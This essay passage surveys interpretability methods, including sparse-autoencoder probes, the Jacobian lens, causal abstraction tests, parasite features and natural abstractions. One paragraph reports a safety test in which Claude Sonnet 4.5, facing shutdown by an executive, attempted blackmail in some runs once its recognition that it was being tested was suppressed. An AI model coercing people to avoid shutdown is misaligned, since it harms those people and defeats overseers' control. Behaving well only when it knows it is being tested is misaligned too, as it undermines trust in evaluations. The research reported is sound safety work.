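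Sparse autoencoders have also been less useful than many people had hoped for building probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a user has harmful intentions. If the features in a dictionary are the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should generalise better to unfamiliar kinds of text than one built from raw activations. When an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025, the probes built on sparse autoencoders mostly generalised no better than those built on raw activations, and the team later changed its strategy.

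This counts against the idea that the dictionaries contain a model's true units. They can still be useful because they can reveal things nobody was looking for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of something people already want to detect. For example, researchers could find the features for "rabbit" at the line break without first suspecting that Haiku prepares rhymes there.

### Words a model is ready to say

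Another approach uses the words the model already has instead of training a dictionary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked which internal representations a model could put into words and whether it also uses them to reason. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what each layer's activations dispose the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. If someone nudges the activations at one layer, the activations at the last layer change too, both for that token and for later ones. For small nudges, a table of numbers called a Jacobian describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. If J is the average table for a layer, x a list of activations there, and W the table the model uses to turn final activations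 into token scores, then, apart from a rescaling step,

scores = W J x.

The words with the highest scores form a short list. In any single text, a nudge might make "eight" more likely for reasons peculiar to that text, so averaging helps keep the effects that hold across many contexts.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the spider and ant directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

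They repeated this with 50 questions that each had an unspoken intermediate step. The swap made the model rank the expected new answer first in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. If the spider direction simply contained some of the direction for "eight", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

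A concept is more useful for explanation if many parts of the model use the same representation of it. The researchers tested this by replacing France with China in prompts that asked for the capital, the language or the continent, and the model gave the answers for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept had barely appeared in the lens before the swap.

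#### What runs without these words

The lens directions account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. The researchers built directions for unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions further on.

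Some abilities of language models hardly depend on named concepts. Researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The same was true of line breaking, which Anthropic had earlier explained by curves that represent the number of characters. While the model was continuing a passage with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use a quantity without putting it in a form it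 can report, and the geometrical explanation is better than a list of words for such behaviour.

Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token had a similarly uneven effect. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero, but Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own output.

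The team also used the lens on a safety test in which an AI assistant discovers that an executive plans to shut the assistant down and is having an affair. As the model processed the emails, "leverage", "blackmail", "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. Without intervention, the model's reasoning described the situation as a test in 71 per cent of runs, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, its reasoning mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refrained in most runs, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

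#### How much weight the words can bear

The lens returns a ranked list of words whatever the activations contain, so its output's resemblance to human concepts proves nothing by itself. The evidence comes from the interventions, which often changed answers as one would expect from the words. But the interventions also failed in a substantial share of trials, and the researchers sometimes could not make sense of the words.

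In its basic form, the lens has a direction only for concepts that fit into one token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. It can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the spider has eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues have no general way to predict which tasks will depend on these representations.

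*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a model's verbalizable representations to a global workspace, a theory in neuroscience on which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once. The paper takes no position on whether a model has experiences. Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes the views of Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example of the lens on an open model. Most of the larger experiments require access to Anthropic's own models, and so far readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of the results.

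### Training a model to describe activations

Other methods use a language model to describe activations in full sentences. An earlier version needs no training and works by copying an activation into a prompt that asks for its meaning, then letting the model continue the text. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to train models for this task, in two main ways.

The first is an oracle, a model that receives activations together with a question about them and is trained on examples with known answers. Researchers can test its accuracy by asking about things that the accompanying text doesn't reveal. This is a better test than asking what the text is about, which an oracle could often get right without using the activations. Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 on models that had been given extra training on particular facts or tendencies, and their oracles recovered some of this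 information from the activations.

The second is a natural-language autoencoder. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must carry, so the method has a built-in measure of accuracy. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph in place of the list of feature strengths.

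However, that measure applies to the description as a whole, not to each statement in it. A description could include an invented detail without making the rebuilt activation less accurate, if the second model has learned to ignore that detail. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express relationships the lens can't, but require far more resources and carry a greater risk of confabulation, meaning plausible statements with no basis in the activations. So a fluent description, like an attribution graph, is best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

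### The search for organs

Even if every feature had an accurate name, 30 million names would be too many for a person to learn. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah hoped that features would turn out to belong to larger structures. Anatomists explain the body through organs such as the heart and systems such as the respiratory system, rather than one small vein at a time. Olah quoted Voss and colleagues, who had asked in 2021 whether a neural network might have something comparable.

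The simplest structure he had in mind was a family of features that differ in one variable. An image classifier may have detectors for the same shape at many angles, with connections that follow the same pattern for each angle. Some language models seem to have neurons for "word X in language Y". A person who understood such a family could work out what each member does without studying it individually, just as people can understand a large database without reading every entry.

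Olah also pointed to image classifiers whose designers had split some layers into separate branches. Related neurons tended to gather in the same branch, and a similar arrangement appeared to exist even in networks without branches. He thought superposition was hiding such structure in language models, because networks work best when the features packed together are largely unrelated. He hoped that once researchers had separated the features, the connections between them would show how they were organised.

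A map of how features connect across all prompts has proved hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues calculated these connections and found many strong ones between features that are never active together and so never influence each other in practice. When they restricted the map to features active in two-digit addition, it became much easier to read and most connections made sense, but it covered only that skill. Grouping features into supernodes doesn't solve the problem either, because a researcher chooses the groups for a single prompt. In a question about acronyms, for example, a researcher may group three features for the word "digital" only because the word begins with D.

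Automation can at least produce such groups faster. *ADAG* uses a clustering program to sort the features for a set of questions about capitals into 64 groups, then has a language model describe the groups. In 2023, Olah compared using AI for interpretability to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, and admitted to a similar aesthetic dislike of it. His more practical worry was whether people should trust one AI system to check the safety of another.

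Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, look for structure on a larger scale. They recorded which of 16,384 features per layer were active together over a million tokens in two small versions of Google's Gemma 3. They then analysed the resulting network with methods that neuroscientists use to find communities and hubs in the brain. This can identify groups of features that might be organs. But features may be active together just because their topics occur together, so researchers would still have to intervene on a whole group to find out whether it does a particular job.

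As of late 2026, the best candidate is the set of representations that Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace. In Sonnet 4.5, it occupies a definite range of layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end, and holds about 25 lens directions at a time. In these layers, the blocks of neurons amplify lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, seems to specialise in passing on lens directions.

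When the researchers disabled the top 1 per cent of heads in the region by this measure, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for randomly chosen heads. But the share of trials in which the model could report a concept that the researchers had planted in its activations fell from 54 per cent to 9 per cent. Damage to an organ should have roughly this effect, impairing one function and sparing most others.

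The workspace also has a limited capacity, which depends on how its contents are related. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read appeared in the lens at once. When the list was 80 words from a single category, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not read yet. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category rather than remembering the individual words. This is a little like a chess master remembering several pieces as one chunk, although a list of animals is a much simpler pattern than a castled king.

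The comparison with anatomy is limited because an anatomist can say where the heart ends, while the lens captures the workspace only approximately, and the researchers found no clearly separate modules around it. They identified the workspace by asking what a model can put into words, so it was likely to be the part that people find easiest to read. The other nine tenths or more of the variation in the activations includes most of the model's grammar and bookkeeping, and nobody has yet divided it into named parts.

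## How can one tell a true abstraction from a plausible story?

An explanation of a neural network can predict every output correctly and still be wrong about the steps in between. For example, two people can add 1, 3 and 5 in different ways, one starting with 1 + 3 and the other with 3 + 5. Both get 9, and however many sums they do, their answers alone will never show who uses which method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful over a given range of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it specifies for each layer closely match that layer's activations. A pocket calculator is a behaviourally faithful model of any network that adds perfectly, but it is very unlikely to be an explanatorily faithful one.

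To check for the second kind, a researcher has to translate between the terms of the explanation, such as "the sum of the first two numbers", and a list of activations. Most difficulties in testing explanations come from that translation.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. This extends the condition for a good coarse-graining, that summarising a system before advancing it gives the same result as summarising it afterwards. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a small network that correctly adds three numbers and has three neurons, L1, L2 and L3, between its inputs and its output.

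1. State a hypothesis. The network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum S, keeps the third number separately, and adds it to S at the end. The neuron L3 holds S.
2. Run the simple model on two inputs. For 1, 3, 5 it gets S = 4 and an output of 9. For 4, 5, 6 it gets S = 9 and an output of 15.
3. Swap the value in the simple model. With the second S in the first calculation, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
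4. Make the same swap in the network. Run it on both inputs, copy L3's activation from the second run into the first, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the outputs. If the network also gives 14, that supports the hypothesis.

Researchers call step 4 an interchange intervention. Suppose L3 held the sum of the last two numbers instead. Its value for 4, 5, 6 would be 11, and the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12. If L3 played no part in the calculation, the output would stay at 9. So a single swap can distinguish three hypotheses that predict the same output for every input when nothing is swapped.

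One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. A network can get every ordinary input right and still score below 100 per cent on this measure. If it does, it solves the task differently from the proposed abstraction at least some of the time.

A larger network may spread S over many neurons, so that no single activation corresponds to it. Researchers then need an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations at one layer as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for S. They swap the numbers that stand for S between the two runs, then apply the map in reverse to get activations the network can continue from. The usual method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map automatically until as many swaps as possible produce the output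 the hypothesis predicts. Researchers thus fit the map to the same kind of test the hypothesis is supposed to pass.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this kind leave only one explanation standing. They trained a network so small that they could search through the candidates systematically. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build this from simpler logical operations:

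(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The team first searched for circuits by removing parts of the network and checking whether what was left still gave the right answers alone. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, or 45,543 in all.

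They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with each other because they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

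As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the team added, so many different mechanisms can easily agree on all of them. When the team trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four gates. This suggests that richer behaviour narrows the choice of explanations, but perhaps not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

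Simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. One could also argue that people don't need a unique explanation. For example, classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that, for some purposes, an explanation may only need to help people predict or control the network.

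This response works for explanations that agree about every intervention, since the choice between them then makes no practical difference. If two explanations disagree about an intervention, an experiment can rule out at least one of them. So the large numbers are mainly a reason to test an explanation against specific rivals, as Zhong and colleagues did with the clock and pizza algorithms.

### When the map does the work

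The test also depends on how flexible the alignment map is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any map is allowed, practically any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that each layer's activations preserve all the information about the input, and that for every output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.

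This causes trouble because, if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can do the computation itself. It can extract both inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply activations that lead to that answer, leaving the network only to pass on the result.

The team showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a model had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the correct answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. With a flexible map, the team reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. On another task, they reached over 80 per cent with a small random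 network.

These scores came from examples kept out of the map's training, so testing on more examples of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. It was clearer in the training history of one model with 410 million parameters, which began to master the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored nearly 100 per cent both before and after that point. Linear maps, which only form weighted sums of the activations, had scores that rose roughly as the model's ability did, and they approached a perfect score only when it was fully trained.

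This favours restricting the map to linear functions, as most researchers do. The restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a non-linear variable that plays a causal role in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that language models encode some concepts non-linearly too. If they are right, a linear map would miss true explanations. Neuroscientists commonly use linear maps to compare brains with models, and critics have called these maps both too permissive and too restrictive.

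Another possible restriction is on where the network represents each variable of the simple model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the model and the network can agree under all corresponding interventions without anyone knowing these locations. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, requires a separate block of the network's variables for each variable of the simple model, so a researcher cannot use the same activations as evidence for two different variables.

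#### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false explanations, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026). Imagine a language model that writes "is" when an internal number, n, is negative and "are" when n is positive. Another number, g, is −1 if the subject is a man and 1 if the subject is a woman, but nothing later in the model uses g.

One absurd hypothesis is that the model writes "is" after "man" and "are" after "woman". To test it, we can use a linear map to replace g and n with their sum and difference, and use the sum as the variable to swap.

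| Sentence | g | n | g + n | g − n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The man, with the woman's value of g + n | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

After the swap, n is positive and the model writes "are", as the hypothesis predicted. But g never affects n when the model runs normally. The map has combined g, which distinguishes the two inputs, with n, an unrelated number that changes the output. The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature.

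They found one for this hypothesis in Pythia-1b, a real language model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation of the activations. The model's ordinary outputs contradict the hypothesis, so nobody would be fooled. Their second case is more worrying, because the hypothesis is the carrying rule that people learn at school. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Adding 27 + 64 = 91 involves carrying a 1, but adding 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model has a variable for the carry, swapping in its value from the second sum should change 91 to 81. They found a map through which swaps like this had strong effects.

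They then removed the two directions the map had used, and the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent when they removed two random directions. The directions were enough to change the answer, but the model hardly needed them to add. This is strong evidence but not quite proof because, as the team admits, models sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of representation, which they take from Harding, helps explain what went wrong. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and intervening on them can make the network treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. In the imaginary model, g carries information about the subject's gender, but the model doesn't use it. A test that measures only whether swaps succeed can miss this.

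### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

All these tests require someone to propose an algorithm or interpret a circuit. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work in the same way, which can be answered without doing either.

They begin by changing parts of each network that don't matter for the task, which produces variants that should still use the same method. They then take two variants of network A and one of network B, and check whether the first variant of A has activations more similar to those of the other A or to those of B. Similarity here means how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. After many repetitions, in both directions, they calculate

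score = 1 − |p_A + p_B − 1|,

where p_A is the share of trials in which a variant of A was closer to its own kind, and p_B is the same for B. If the networks use the same method, each share should be about a half, and the score is about 1. If variants are always closer to their own kind, both shares are 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. For each program, they produced 100 networks that carry it out. Networks with the same program scored high. The score averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it also reflected that two ways of sorting have more in common than sorting and counting do.

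Sun and Toneva also applied it to the task with the two names. Earlier studies had concluded that two sizes of GPT-2 share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. The scores agreed with those studies, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, people could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But a high score doesn't show what the shared method is. For these language models, Sun and Toneva also relied on the earlier studies to decide which parts were safe to change, so a mistake in those studies could affect the score.

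### Testing the tests

The sorting and counting programs are a control with a known answer. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor was an earlier control of this kind. Some of its transistors falsely appeared to be specific to one game, but researchers could correct that impression using a textbook account of how the chip works, which we lack for brains and trained networks.

The chip had a real structure to find, but a network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method reports meaningful concepts in one, they must come from somewhere else. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied this control to the kind of network behind language models and found that scores assigned to features automatically, without a person judging each one, did not distinguish trained networks from random ones.

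A likely reason is that text has patterns of its own. Even random weights will turn the word "Texas" into a distinctive set of activations, so a feature can respond to that word and get a sensible label, although the network can't use the word for anything. The label would then describe the input accurately without explaining any of the network's computation.

Interchange interventions need the same control. Sutter and colleagues mention earlier studies in which these interventions scored above chance on random networks, even without very flexible maps. A score of 80 per cent on a trained network is little evidence of a learned abstraction if an untrained network scores the same. Reporting both scores would show how much of the result is due to training.

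### Do researchers put their own categories into the model?

Controls can't settle where the categories come from. Pafla, Larson and colleagues raise this objection in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (June 2026). Their main example is Anthropic's attribution graph for the Dallas prompt. Researchers grouped and named its features by hand, so Pafla and colleagues think the concepts came largely from people. They cite Smith's warning about "inscription errors", in which people impose their assumptions on a system and then mistake them for discoveries about it. They also doubt that causal models help, because the variables must be chosen in advance, when it may be unclear which ones matter.

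Some of this is right. The carrying variable in Llama appears to be such an error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise argue that every explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and theories. Even a sparse autoencoder, which finds features without labels, relies on the assumption that only a few features are active at once and that they combine linearly.

But a category can come from a person and still describe the network correctly. To tell whether it does, we need an experiment that could show it to be wrong. Anthropic ran such an experiment when it replaced the Texas group with one for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento". The researchers had not trained a map to produce that answer, and if the Texas group had been an arbitrary collection, there would have been no reason to expect California's capital.

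Human categories also often fail such tests, as in many of Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps. If researchers were only reading their own assumptions back, the categories would presumably pass more often.

Sorting features by hand still leaves a lot of room for choice. In a stricter experiment, researchers would fix the groups using one set of prompts, write down the expected effects of each intervention, and only then test the interventions on other prompts. Ideally, a second person would also group the features independently, so that the accuracy of the two sets of predictions could be compared. Even these experiments can only test variables that someone has thought of. If the network uses a concept people have no name for, a successful test of a familiar concept won't reveal it.

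Pafla and colleagues prefer a different standard, which they illustrate with a clinic deciding which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Staff add 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for raised troponin in the blood, and 0.5 for age over 65, and subtract 1 if the pain clearly has another cause. Patients with at least 2 points see the specialist that day. An older patient with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. If the troponin result then comes back high, the total rises to 2.5, and everyone can see that this result changed the decision. A chatbot in the same role gives fluent reasons, but when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

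They conclude that a system is explainable when people can rely on such connections in their work, and that graphs of a model's insides seldom provide them. That is a fair complaint for the clinic's staff, who can't run experiments on activations, but it concerns who can use an explanation, not whether it is true. Their standard also resembles the one behind interchange interventions, because both involve changing one thing and checking whether it has the expected effect.

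### Criteria and tests

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations to be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments, and precise enough to guide interventions. More specific criteria would help, given how explanations have gone wrong.

| What an abstraction should do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Match the network's internal steps | Swap intermediate values between inputs and compare the outputs with the predicted ones |
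| Hold beyond the cases used to find it | Write down predictions for a different kind of input, then run the network |
| Owe its success to what the network has learned | Repeat the whole procedure on a copy with random weights, and with a hypothesis known to be false |
| Describe something the network needs | Remove it, and compare the damage with that from removing a random part of the same size |
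| Do better than its rivals | Find an intervention about which they disagree, and carry it out |
| Help a person reason | Give it to someone who did not produce it, and ask what the network will do |

The tests are most useful together. The carrying variable did well on the swap tests but failed the removal test. A feature that only detects a word could pass a removal test if the word matters to the answer, but people still wouldn't learn from it what the network does with the word.

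The wave account of modular addition comes closer to meeting all six criteria than any other explanation of a trained network described so far. It passed the removal tests, and the rival accounts also include the waves. The account of Dallas and Austin passed a demanding swap test, but it explains a much smaller part of what its model does. Neither study included the last test in the table, which requires human subjects.

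## Do networks use concepts that people have or can learn?

An explanation helps people reason only if they have, or can learn, the concepts it uses. Labels such as "Texas" suggest that language models share many human concepts, but some overlap is expected because these models learn from text that people wrote. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reports some evidence of human chess concepts inside it. Kim also describes an attempt to teach grandmasters concepts that AlphaZero seems to have and people lack. So a network can probably have both human and unfamiliar concepts, and how well people can understand it depends on how many are unfamiliar and how many of the unfamiliar ones they can learn.

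### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives a general reason to expect networks and people to share some concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some fairly small summaries of the world keep the information that matters for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds and machines should converge on them. For example, a mouse fleeing from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair. Most other creatures with an interest in the cat would track the same things.

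Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. A latent variable is a quantity that someone infers and does not observe directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be observations of two parts of the world. A latent variable L is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows L, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
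- Redundancy: one can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature very precisely from either X₁ or X₂, and once we know it, learning X₁ gives us practically no more information about X₂. The velocity of a single molecule is not a natural latent, because we can't work it out from the other region. The fact that the container holds gas is not one either. We can learn it from both regions, but it doesn't explain why they are equally hot.

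Now suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables, A and B. Both variables satisfy mediation, so each accounts for everything the two observations have in common. If A is also redundant, each observation contains A, so B must contain it too. Alice can then be sure that someone who knows B could work out A, whatever B is.

The converse also holds, so natural latents are the only variables that come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since anyone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. He could also use X₂. For Alice's concept to be translatable in every case, people must therefore be able to work it out from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

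The theorem still works when its conditions hold only approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, compared with 1 bit if heads and tails were equally likely. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

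### Objections to the hypothesis

In 2023, critics of Wentworth's programme pointed out that its results concern information and ignore how a mind or machine encodes it. Cryptographers use functions that scramble a number without losing any information but are practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's variable were a scrambled version of the temperature, it would determine the temperature, but nobody could practically recover the temperature from it. The 2025 theorem has the same limit. A person needs a translation that is easy to carry out, just as a test of causal abstraction needs an alignment map that doesn't perform the network's computation itself.

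Another objection is that the results depend on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position then reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But physicists often describe two particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. The redundancy then disappears, because you can't tell the side from the distance. Wentworth has replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them. That is plausible for gases and cats, but less so inside a neural network, where any unit in one layer can affect any unit in the next.

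The critics also complained that the theorems of the time dealt with infinite limits, whereas useful concepts work at finite distances, and that nobody had run a major experiment. *Natural Latents* answers the first complaint by allowing for approximation, but it doesn't report an experiment on a trained network.

It is also unclear how many concepts the definition covers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't exist for every pair of observations. The number three is a natural concept by most standards, but someone who sees only one of three objects on a floor, such as a sweater, can't tell that there are three. Someone who finds a natural latent in a network has good reason to expect that people can share it, but the theory doesn't show that most of what a language model represents consists of natural latents.

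### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

There is also direct evidence that different learners converge on similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could do only if they already divided up the world much as the adults around them do. Engineers can also merge separate neural networks, or graft part of one onto another, and get a working network. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable.

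Older comparisons gave mixed results. In 2014, researchers compared image classifiers and found many features that matched across networks, but also several that appeared in only one. In 2019, others found that copies of the language model BERT from different training runs generalised differently.

Studies of individual tasks from 2025 and 2026 also give mixed results. Hundreds of networks trained on modular addition learned the same geometry, and models from two companies used the two-step route from Dallas to Austin. But Sun and Toneva's scores suggest that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve the task with the two names in different ways.

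These results are compatible if different networks tend to represent the same concepts but don't always use them in the same way. In that case, a person who learned one model's concepts could reuse many of them to understand another, but would have to work out its circuits separately. Convergence between networks doesn't show that their concepts are human ones, since two networks trained on similar data could easily share concepts that no person has.

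### Olah's curve

How much a network's concepts overlap with human ones may also depend on how capable the network is. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger wrote in 2019 after long discussions with Olah, describes a curve relating a model's interpretability to its strength.

1. The simplest models are easy to understand. In linear regression, for example, each coefficient shows how much one input contributes to the answer.
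2. Somewhat stronger models are harder, because they don't have enough capacity for the concepts they need and make do with confused ones.
3. Still stronger models have room for the proper concepts, so they become easier to understand again. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 clearer than the older and weaker AlexNet.
4. Around human level, the trend reverses. The concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

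Olah has since asked people not to take the curve too seriously. He drew it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition that might not be true. When someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would lie on it, he could only speculate. He hoped that people could still understand its concepts with effort, and expected to need more effort as concepts became more alien.

Image classifiers have not kept getting clearer. In a later experiment, researchers collected more than 120,000 responses from people about 767 units in nine image models. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old, and the newest seemed even harder. This is evidence against the third stage of the curve, but it is not decisive, because the experiment tested units one at a time and could have missed clear concepts hidden by superposition.

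Olah thinks superposition contributes more than confused concepts do to the difficulty of understanding language models. There is a little evidence that larger language models have more usable concepts. Gurnee and colleagues' concept swaps succeeded more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5, though no more often in the still larger Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet.

Small networks don't fit a single curve either. People can understand the network for modular addition far better than ARC's much smaller one, so the task evidently matters as well as the model's strength. A language model can also be far better than people at one task and worse at another, so "human level" isn't one point on the curve. The curve's last stage could already apply to some parts of a model and not to others.

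### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that the differences between human and machine concepts are too large to ignore.

1. People and machines divide up the world differently. Even where a network appears to have a human concept, such as sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), a closer look will reveal differences.
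2. Understanding and controlling a machine is therefore a problem of communication. People have to be able to refer to the machine's concepts, and to get their own across to it.
3. Useful words have a middling level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever come up, while "thing" tells a listener almost nothing.
4. A familiar word for an unfamiliar concept misleads people. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked sentiment fairly well and called it the sentiment neuron. A new name would have reminded them that its concept might differ from the human one.
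5. New words combine with old ones, so people can use them in sentences nobody has said before.

They conclude that people need neologisms, new words for concepts that existing words miss. Kim's favourite example from human language is the Korean word "jeong", which means an affection that is stronger than liking, weaker than love, and develops only over time. Even this explanation leaves out much of what a Korean speaker understands by the word.

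Most of the argument depends on the first premise, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim illustrate with examples but assume rather than prove. In one example, adding a meaningless word to a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, for reasons nobody can follow. In another, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, astonished experts in 2016, and people have yet to work out the general idea behind it.

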